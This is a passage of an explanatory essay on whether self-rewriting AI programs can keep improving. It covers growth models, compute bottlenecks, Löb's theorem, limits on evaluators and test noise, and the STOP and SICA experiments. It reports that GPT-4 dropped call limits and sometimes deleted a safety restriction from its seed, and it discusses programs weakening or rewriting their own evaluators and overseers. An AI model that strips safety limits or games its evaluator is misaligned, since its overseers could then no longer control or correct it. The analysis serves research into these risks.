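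Speed can keep growing without limit even when each pass gains less than the last. If the gain on each pass were 20% divided by the pass number (20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and so on), the speed would eventually exceed any limit, but it would take 21 passes to double and about 65,000 to reach ten times the original. If every pass costs as much as the first, most of them would not be worth paying for.

Gains can also end because the program gets worse at improving itself. Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, points out that bugs which don't affect performance are hard to detect, so they may build up over many generations until together they break something. He also suggests that a program's complexity may grow faster than its intelligence, so a program that could at first analyse itself completely could lose that ability as it improves. He doesn't estimate how likely either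 problem is.

A more ordinary reason is that the test has become too easy. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the better ones. Once an agent has learned everything a fixed test suite can distinguish, its improvement slows or stalls. This is weak evidence of how good the program could become, because a harder test might lead to further improvement.

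### A model of research that feeds on itself

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it succeeds. Let A be the quality of some software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of A is

(dA/dt)/A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ will be lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

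If a fixed number of people do all the research, growth slows down whenever β is above zero. If the software does the research, R rises along with A. In the simplest case R equals A, and the growth rate becomes

c × A<sup>λ−β</sup>.

Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and A starts at 1, growing at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

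If β is 0.25, the growth rate rises with the square root of A. The first doubling takes about 10 months, and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit into 2.9 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something the model leaves out must limit the growth before then, though A may already have increased a great deal.

If β is 1.25, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the square root of A. The first doubling takes about 14 months, and each later one takes 41% longer than the one before. A reaches about 20 after ten years and about 1,270 after a hundred. Growth keeps slowing but never stops, so a β greater than λ isn't enough to produce a ceiling.

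Research effort may also rise less than proportionally with software quality. If R = A<sup>φ</sup>, growth accelerates only when φ × λ > β. If φ is 0.2, even the first example would slow down, because φ × λ would be only 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15.

### When thought can't replace experiments

AI researchers need time to think of ideas and computers to test them. A better program may come up with a thousand times as many ideas, but a fixed set of computers can test only a limited number of them.

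The model can include this by making research effort depend on both thought, which rises with A, and experiments, E, which stay fixed:

R = A<sup>a</sup> × E<sup>1−a</sup>.

*a* is the weight of thought, and more of one input can partly make up for less of the other. R now rises only as A<sup>a</sup>, so growth accelerates if *a* × λ is greater than β. In the example with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.25, *a* must be above one third. If experiments matter so much that *a* is below one third, growth that would otherwise have accelerated slows down.

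In the extreme case, no amount of thought can replace an experiment, and research effort equals whichever input is scarcer. Suppose the computers can test exactly as many ideas as the first version of the software produces. Better versions then add nothing to research effort, while improvements keep getting harder to find. With β still at 0.25, growth falls from 100% a year at the start to 29% a year after ten years and 4% after a hundred.

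Fixed computing power can also impose an actual ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is now the quality of the training algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. If T is 100, improving the algorithms from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference until someone adds computers.

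They offer this case because there is good evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. But large runs may have benefited more because researchers expected to have more computing power every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. If their computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found different algorithms.

Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model has two steps that take 50 hours each. If AI makes one of them a hundred times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, so training is not quite twice as fast. Even an infinite speed-up of that step would save only another half hour. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then is held back by the part that AI can't improve.

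Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggests that agents may do well at improving prompts and the code around a model, because trying out many changes costs little. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is harder to improve because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive. If this is right, a self-rewriting agent could replace its whole scaffold, including the seed, and then stall when it tries to improve the base model.

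In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far researchers and experiments can replace each other. They looked at how spending on each changed with their relative prices. If computing for experiments gets cheaper and companies spend a larger share of their budget on it, that suggests they can use it in place of researchers. If the share falls, they probably need both in fairly fixed proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One problem is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments.

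### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In another 2025 report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause an explosion in software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite it among studies which find that building on earlier progress is not enough to keep software progress accelerating. In the growth model, this means β is greater than zero. This finding doesn't show whether λ is greater than β, which is what matters once AI does the research.

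Cunningham and colleagues try to answer that with current data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if growth speeds up even when human labor, computing power and all other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research**, which is λ/β in the growth model. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so it is 1.
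- **The response of capability to better algorithms.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate is 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in computing power, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more computers.
- **The response of research effort to capability**, for which there is almost no direct evidence.

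The last number therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster, but in a 2026 survey, engineers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09<sup>16</sup> is roughly 4. At 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

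This conclusion is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. Using that figure instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so 9% is enough to pass it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

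Two members of the team also wrote a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power. But they don't find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That gap is much larger than the one between 9% and 15%, and the difference between the estimates shows how little the available data settle.

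Some of his evidence comes from OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Its models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July's result was no better than the average. By comparison, on METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours.

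Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest, while acknowledging that the two kinds of task aren't directly comparable. The figures also leave out some of the help AI gives. A model that does a day's work but needs one correction hasn't worked alone, yet it has still saved the researcher most of a day.

In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running a great many agents to make up for their individual weakness mostly adds speed. More agents get through a list of problems faster, but on harder problems the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may level off. In the growth model, that would mean a low λ for effort that comes from extra copies. Naam grants that there is less experimental data on this than he would like.

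Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises this dispute and adds a case on each side. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving famous open problems. The comparison may hold for the thinking involved, but whether it holds for AI research as a whole depends on how much experiments matter, because a new training method, unlike a proof, usually can't be checked without training a model.

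The newest evidence is METR's 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

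Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also reports that METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

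thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation from the report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But an acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself. In the example where growth slows, with λ at 0.75 and β at 1.25, a sudden doubling of research effort raises the growth rate by 68% at once, and afterwards growth slows down again. Also, METR ruled out only that training compute had begun to grow *faster*. It was still growing, whereas the test for self-sustaining acceleration holds it fixed. The report is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but not that the process would continue without more computers and people.

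### Hardware, real-world testing and physical limits

Most of these estimates concern software. In October 2026 Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covered a Chinese proposal for "the last AI built by humans", a system that would create its own successors. Bentley objects to such plans, arguing that the system would have to improve its training, hardware and real-world testing as well as its software.

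These steps can be much slower than writing code. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming because checking an answer is easier than finding one. For the same reason, AlphaZero could master chess in four hours of playing against itself. A program that runs a factory or treats patients can't make a million attempts overnight, and a simulation helps only as far as it is accurate.

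Bentley's objection is strongest against a rapid explosion in general ability. It is weaker over longer periods, because AI can help design chips and earn money to buy more of them. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in a larger version of their model but expect the loops to be slower. Politics may slow them further. Local opposition got at least 20 American data center projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. The objection hardly applies to a program with a narrow task, such as sorting lists, because such a program can test its rewrites on the computer it already has.

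Physics ultimately limits how much computation matter and energy can perform, and Yampolskiy cites work on this limit by Hans Bremermann, Jacob Bekenstein and Seth Lloyd. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. The largest supercomputers of the mid-2020s, which weigh many tons, perform about 10<sup>18</sup>. If their speed doubled every year, they would take more than a century to reach Lloyd's figure. The limit therefore rules out endless growth but gives no reason to expect a stall soon.

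### What a stall leaves of the seed

A program that has stopped improving can still replace more of the seed's text if its evaluator accepts rewrites that are only as good as the current version. Suppose each rewrite replaces a random tenth of the program's lines, and the program finds eight real improvements and then no more. If the evaluator accepts only improvements, the program freezes with about 43% of its original lines. If it also accepts equally good rewrites, the rewriting can continue until almost none of the seed's text is left.

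A system can also improve rapidly without changing its human-written program. AlphaZero became much stronger at chess as it trained, but the training code people had written stayed the same. Everything it learned went into the weights of its neural network. A recursively improving system could similarly keep a small core that runs the tests and installs new versions, while everything around the core improved faster and faster. Conversely, AI can write most of the new code without being able to improve itself on its own. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that no AI system could yet build its successor without significant human involvement.

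Where a program stalls also affects seed dependence. Yampolskiy suggests that if intelligence has an upper limit, all self-improving systems will eventually reach it. They would then shrink their code to run faster, arriving at the same smallest program whatever seed they started from. Seed dependence would then be zero because improvement had stopped. He allows for exceptions, such as several equally short programs that are equally intelligent, or systems built for different environments.

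The programs that have stalled, such as EURISKO, stopped far below any such limit. A program that stops at a local maximum usually stops at one it could reach from its starting point by small improvements. Two different seeds may therefore become very different programs, and each program's behavior will still depend on its seed even if none of the seed's text is left.

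## Can a program tell that its rewrite is better?

A program may stop improving early because it can't recognise a better version of itself even when it has written one. People wrote the first evaluator, and it has to stay if the program can't judge its successors reliably. Some of the seed code then always remains and the human objective stays in force, which supports both the view that everything traces back to the programmer and the view that the objective outlasts the code. If the program can write an evaluator at least as good as the first, it could replace all the seed code in practice as well as in theory.

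A program can judge a rewrite by proving that it is better or by testing it.

### Rice's theorem and programs that are easy to check

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs compute, rather than of their text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. For example, no general procedure can check whether a program sorts every list correctly, though it's easy to check whether the program contains the word "sort".

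No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts lists correctly, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program H ever stops, one could write a new program that first runs H and then sorts its list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when H stops, so a procedure that could check the sorting would also determine whether H stops.

Yampolskiy lists this problem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, because a system that searches through all possible programs would have to test each one for properties such as being very intelligent. But he accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid it. A self-rewriting program only has to judge the programs it writes, and it can write ones that are easy to judge. If it uses only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start, every rewrite will eventually stop.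 If it makes only changes from a list of proven equivalences, such as replacing x × 2 with x + x, every rewrite will compute the same thing as the original. However, a program restricted in this way has to pass over good rewrites that it can't check.

He also points out that a program would need to test for intelligence above its own level, which nobody knows how to do in general. This doesn't matter for tasks whose answers are easy to check. For example, a program that could never find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can check two proposed factors in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. There is no similarly quick way to check a ten-year business plan.

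### Löb's theorem

A program that wants proof before it changes itself has a more specific problem, which comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. As *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains, it covers any logical system at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Call the system S and let X be any statement. Then:

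If S proves "if S proves X, then X", S also proves X.

The statement in quotation marks means only that S is reliable about X. If S could prove this statement when X is 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If S proves L, then X." Gödel's methods make it possible to write L in S. Assume that S proves "if S proves X, then X".

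1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also prove that it proves L. Together with L, this gives X, so S proves X.
2. By the assumption, X follows. So if S proves L, then X.
3. That is exactly what L states. S can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so S has now proved L.
4. S can therefore also prove that it proves L, and from this and L it proves X.

### Why a proof-based agent rejects its own successor

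In a 2013 draft, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build other agents. They asked which properties "tile", meaning that each agent passes them on to the next.

For example, a program that runs a chemical plant might be allowed to open a valve only after proving in S that doing so is safe. It evaluates whether to install a successor that has the same rule and uses the same system S but runs ten times faster.

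1. The program can't go through the successor's decisions one by one, because the successor will face situations that the program has not worked out. It needs a general proof that whatever the successor does is safe.
2. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will open a valve only if S proves that this is safe.
3. It still needs to prove that if S proves that opening a valve is safe, then it is safe.
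4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this only about valves that it already proves are safe to open. It can't prove it for every valve the successor might consider, because some of them are dangerous.

So the program rejects a successor that has the same standards and is only faster. The mathematician Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that such a machine can't confirm that its reasoning is sound even before the change. The lack of a proof is therefore not evidence against the successor. By the same standard, the program couldn't justify leaving itself in charge of the valves tomorrow.

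### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to have each successor reason in a weaker system. Let S<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic, let S<sub>1</sub> be S<sub>0</sub> plus axioms stating that whatever S<sub>0</sub> proves is true, and so on. A program that reasons in S<sub>100</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in S<sub>99</sub>. After 100 rewrites, the program reasons in S<sub>0</sub> and can't approve a successor in this way.

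Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions without this limit. Weaver describes them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and the agents' power to prove things never falls below a set level. But an agent that relies on its successors can run into what Yampolskiy calls the procrastination paradox. If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, each agent can leave it to its successor, and the change may never be made. A small penalty for delay would make acting today the better choice.

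Another possibility, which Weaver mentions, is to restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. Of the remedies, this one would preserve the most of the seed, since the protected part would be human-written code that stays forever.

One can also change the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem needs self-referential sentences and three principles about proof, all used in the steps above. If S proves something, S can prove that it does. S can also prove that this first principle holds in general. And S can prove that if it proves both a statement and "if that statement, then X", it proves X. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and it presents two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to give up or restrict self-reference or one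 of the three principles, so the agent loses some ordinary reasoning about its own reasoning.

Lastly, an agent could settle for probability and install a successor because it is 99% sure that the successor reasons well. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

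The assumptions are strong. One is that the agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how its code works. A policy that involves self-modification is then only as good as one in which the agent leaves its code alone and acts as the modified version would have. This leaves out speed, the main reason to rewrite a program, since a slow program usually can't act like a fast one.

A second assumption rules out failures of coordination between an agent's own decisions. For example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too and miss the $10. Demski and colleagues assume that the agent never gets stuck like this, and they admit that its trust in itself then comes from a "bold and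 unjustifiable assumption". Their theorems concern whether an agent keeps its way of deciding, and don't provide a method for recognising a better program.

Even if Löb's theorem posed no obstacle, proof would not be enough for most rewrites. Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that an agent can prove facts of pure mathematics without observing anything, but that any proof about its environment starts from assumed probabilities. Such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. A program can prove that a rewritten sorting routine gives the same output as the old one, but a proof that the new version will earn more money is only as reliable as its assumptions about customers.

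### The Self-Improvement Problem

If proof is too strict, a program might use a looser evaluator such as a test suite, a reward model or an automated reviewer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask how good any such evaluator can be. In their model, an *enumerator* lists possible replacements for the current program, and a *gate* accepts or rejects each one. The gate must always decide in finite time, but the true score, which defines improvement, may be impossible to compute.

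They prove that no gate can reject every non-improvement and also accept every improvement. A very simple score is enough to show this. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program outputs 0. Now consider a candidate that does the following:

1. It gets its own text by Kleene's theorem and runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
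3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

This candidate is better than the current program exactly when the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

A searcher needs only to return *some* improvement whenever the enumerator's list contains one, which is a weaker requirement than the gate's task of judging every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues show that even this requirement can't always be met, although they let the searcher read the enumerator's code. They construct an enumerator whose first proposal does the opposite of what the searcher predicts, and whose other proposals are all copies of the current program.

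Making the gate random doesn't help. If it errs with probability at most one third, one can compute its exact chance of accepting by running it on every possible sequence of coin tosses. That would give a gate that never errs, which the first theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for the gate is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It is a worst-case result, and a gate that fails only on programs written to contradict it could still be very useful. The result also isn't a reason to keep the human-written evaluator, because a test suite written by people is an automatic gate too, with the same limit as one the program wrote for itself. The theorems don't cover a gate where a person judges each rewrite, but they also don't show that the person would judge any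 better.

A test for rewrites can avoid accepting bad ones by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. A more useful test accepts only rewrites that come with a proof that they are improvements, as in the Gödel machine. A program could list every improvement that a given proof system can prove by going through the possible proofs one at a time. But no program can list all the true improvements and nothing else, so a test that requires proof misses infinitely many of them.

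### What limits on time and proposals restore

The gate can provide both guarantees if it sets limits in advance. Suppose it considers at most 100 proposals and gives each one second to run. It can then run them all and accept one that scores higher in that second than the current program does. The candidate that contradicts the gate no longer works, because it would have to run the gate inside itself. The gate can take up to 100 seconds, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

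But the guarantees now cover only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how much this score can differ from the true one. Suppose a program solves all 20 tasks correctly but too slowly to count. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 20. Each rewrite makes the program solve one of these tasks fast enough to count but fail another. The measured score goes up by one and the true score goes down by one, so the gate accepts the rewrite. After ten rewrites, the program solves ten tasks quickly and fails the other ten, and both scores are 10.

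The loss in this example occurs without any deliberate attempt to get around the gate. Occasionally running the tests with a longer time limit is an easy way to detect it. Such checks are most useful when the rewriter can't predict and prepare for them. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast a score can drift when the program adapts to the schedule.

### How often the best score is just luck

Most systems that rewrite themselves use tests, and test scores contain noise. Suppose a program writes 20 new versions, each of which has a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The standard error of a score, a measure of how far it typically is from the true rate, is

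√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065,

or about 6.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The winner will therefore score around 62%, an apparent gain of 12 points, although it is no better than the other 19.

| Tasks per version | Standard error | Apparent lead of the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.5 points | 12 points |
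| 240 | 3.2 points | 6 points |
| 960 | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 6,000 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |

Testing on four times as many tasks halves the sampling error in a program's score. In practice, a rewrite may need a smaller lead to be judged better if it differs from the previous version by only a few lines, because the two versions tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

Over many rounds, luck can look like steady progress. If the program makes 20 equally good versions in each of 50 rounds and replaces itself whenever one beats the highest score so far, the highest score will reach about 71%, while the true success rate stays at 50%. Each replacement can also remove some of the original program's text.

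Selection still works when the versions really differ. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner on 60 tasks scores about 13 points above average but is really about 2.4 points better. With 960 tasks, the winner scores 6.4 points above average and is really about 4.9 points better.

A *held-out test*, a set of tasks that played no part in the selection, removes the bias. If all 20 versions are equally good, the winner's expected score on 60 new tasks is 50%. The standard error of that score is still 6.5 points, which is small enough to reveal a false gain of 12 points more often than not, but too large to detect a real gain of 5 reliably. A 5-point gain is twice the standard error of the difference when each version is tested on about 800 tasks. If both versions do the same tasks and get different results on only 10% of them, about 160 tasks are enough.

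Detecting a one-point gain takes about 20,000 tasks per version if the versions do separate tasks, 25 times as many as detecting a five-point gain. So as improvements get smaller, recognising them takes more testing. This could also stall a program, even if its next improvement is easy to write.

A held-out test also stops being held out if the program keeps using it to choose between versions. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show that a program can safely reuse one under certain conditions. The whole family of permitted versions and the rules for accepting them must be settled before anyone sees the test results. A rewrite must also lower the measured error by more than

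2ε + τ,

where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any permitted version, and τ is the improvement one wants to guarantee. The factor of 2 allows for the old version having been unlucky and the new one lucky.

This guarantee can be very demanding. With 60 tasks, a fixed list of 1,000 programs and 95% confidence, a standard worst-case formula puts ε at about 30 points, so a rewrite would have to score 60 points higher before the program could accept it. With 10,000 tasks, ε falls to 2.3 points.

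The rule also limits the number of accepted rewrites. If the first version fails 40% of the time, the best permitted version fails 10% of the time, and τ is one percentage point, the program can accept at most 30 rewrites. If each replaced a random tenth of the lines, about 4% of the seed's text would be left after 30 rewrites.

### When a rewrite makes it harder to learn

Wang and colleagues focus mainly on rewrites that let a program represent more possibilities. Such a rewrite can help the program fit the data it has but make it generalise less well to new data.

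Their example is a program that learns to sort numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes. It puts a number in one class if a polynomial is positive there and in the other if it is negative. A straight line can change sign once, and a polynomial of degree *d* can change sign up to *d* times, which is enough to reproduce any labelling of *d* + 1 different numbers.

With 20 examples and a polynomial of degree 19, the program can fit every example perfectly even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin. Its perfect score then gives no reason to trust its prediction for the 21st number. A program that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit will eventually reach such a score, even though each step seemed to be an improvement.

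The *VC dimension* of a family of rules is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying program keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if *all* the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some finite number of examples is enough, whatever the source of the data. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A version with only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, but an endless series of such versions could together contain a rule for every possible labelling.

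The limit depends on what a program can represent, so switching to a different training method doesn't affect it as long as the program chooses from the same rules. A coding agent runs a corresponding risk when it adds memories, code templates or planners to pass a visible test suite, because these additions can increase the range of programs it can produce faster than the tests can distinguish good programs from bad ones.

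This may matter less in practice. Large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. To prove that a program will destroy its ability to learn, they also assume that its objective rewards greater capacity in itself. Without this assumption, the theorem shows only that the program isn't guaranteed to keep learning, and it may still learn well. A growing program can also collect more data, and their rule lets the capacity limit rise with the number of examples.

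The evaluator that Wang and colleagues propose combines this limit with the margin for test scores, and it works only if the program can't weaken it. They suggest making the evaluator unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the same limit. Under the third option, the program could eventually replace all of the evaluator's human-written text, but the limit that people chose would remain. They don't claim to have solved the problem of how to protect whatever protects the evaluator.

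*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human feedback. Training from people's ratings or from written principles affects a program only if the program can still represent the correction and generalise from it. A program that changes how it updates itself, or which edits it accepts, might keep doing well on its current tasks while later corrections have less and less effect. The human objective could then be formally unchanged but have little influence on new versions. This is an inference from the theory, and testing it would require measuring how strongly successive versions respond to the same correction.

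### A test that could settle the matter

Neither route shows that a program can't judge its successors well enough to keep improving. An experiment could test whether a particular system can. Engineers would let the system run until it has written its own evaluator, freeze that evaluator, and have it choose the better rewrite in each of 200 new pairs, as in the test for a changed objective. Outsiders would score the same rewrites on tasks that neither the system nor its evaluator has seen, using enough tasks to make the better rewrite in each pair clear. The engineers would then compare the evaluator's choices with these hidden scores instead of with the original evaluator's choices.

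An evaluator that chose at random would agree with the hidden results on about 100 of the 200 pairs, give or take 7. Agreement on 140 would be strong evidence that the self-written evaluator can recognise improvements. The seed's human-written evaluator should judge the same pairs for comparison. If the self-written evaluator does at least as well, engineers could remove the human-written one without making selection worse on tasks of this kind.

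The engineers would then have to repeat the experiment with evaluators from much later generations, each written by a system that an earlier self-written evaluator had selected. They should use new hidden tasks each time and include rewrites that raise the visible score by exploiting a flaw in the tests. If agreement with the hidden results falls towards 100 pairs over the generations, the system still needs an outside evaluator.

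## What programs that rewrite their own code have changed and kept

People have supplied the evaluator in nearly every experiment so far, and nobody appears to have tested a self-written one in this way. But since 2023 researchers have built many programs that rewrite their own code by calling a language model. Such a program can change its scaffold or the weights of its base model, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by which of these changes. According to the paper, scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo, while model changes are slower but more lasting.

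### STOP and the Gödel Agent

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short seed program that improves other programs. It takes a program and a scoring function, asks a language model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. They then gave this improver its own code to improve. In round *t*, the previous improver writes the next one:

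I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L),

where L is the language model and û scores an improver by how good the programs are that it produces for a test problem. In the main test problem, a hidden rule labels strings of ten bits, some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings.

With GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%, and the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds. An improver from the fourth round also beat the seed on five problems it had not trained on. On one of them, a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, it scored 75%, compared with 21% for the seed.

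Weaker models made the program worse. With GPT-3.5 the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. With Mixtral, an open model, the average fell more slowly, partly because most of Mixtral's changes were too small to do harm. Whether the same seed program improved or got worse therefore depended on the language model, which the program could not change.

One GPT-4 improver from the tenth round keeps the three best solutions and at each step either refines them or tries something bolder. The seed had no such strategy, but both programs prompt a model for candidates, score them and return the best.

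STOP also reports what happened to particular lines of its seed, which few papers do. The seed stated limits on how often the program could call the model, and GPT-4 often dropped them "for simplification". Versions that ignored the limits scored better, so selection favoured them until Zelikman and colleagues enforced the limits from outside the program.

In the same study, GPT-4 removed a safety restriction from the seed program in 42 of 10,000 proposed rewrites, and adding a comment against changing the line made no clear difference. If every accepted rewrite carried this 0.42% risk, the restriction would have a 66% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 1.5% chance of surviving 1,000. If removing the restriction raised the program's score, selection would make it even less likely to survive.

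The Gödel Agent followed in 2024, with tools for reading and changing its own logic as it runs. Its developers tested it on reading, mathematics and science questions, not on general programming.

### An agent that edits its whole codebase

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent called SICA edit its entire Python codebase. SICA began as a fairly elaborate program, with tools for handling files, three specialised sub-agents, and an overseer that checked every 30 seconds whether the agent was stuck. It could rewrite all of these, including the overseer.

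In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, picks an improvement and writes the next version. The evaluator gives a new version this score on each problem:

U = 0.5 × result + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

Cost and time count only up to $10 and 300 seconds, and an agent that runs out of time gets half the score.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects in which an agent must fix a reported issue so that the project's tests pass. On a random 50 of these tasks, SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% in 14 rounds, despite a fall from 44% to 27% in round 13, and was 51% in the fifteenth. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000 in model fees. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%.

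Some of the large gain came from the five-minute time limit. The limit probably held down the seed's starting score, because the seed could change a file only by overwriting all of it, which is slow. SICA soon wrote tools that change only the relevant lines. In a separate experiment with mathematics and science questions, which the base model already answered well on its own, rewriting the scaffold barely helped.

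The formula also rewards giving up, which its designers can't have wanted. An agent that immediately gave up on every problem, at no cost, would score 0.5. At the seed's average cost and time, an agent has to solve about 31% of its problems to beat that score. The seed beat it across the four benchmarks combined, and Robeyns and colleagues report no version that learned to give up. But a program that rewrites everything except its evaluator can't fix such flaws.

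### The Darwin Gödel Machine

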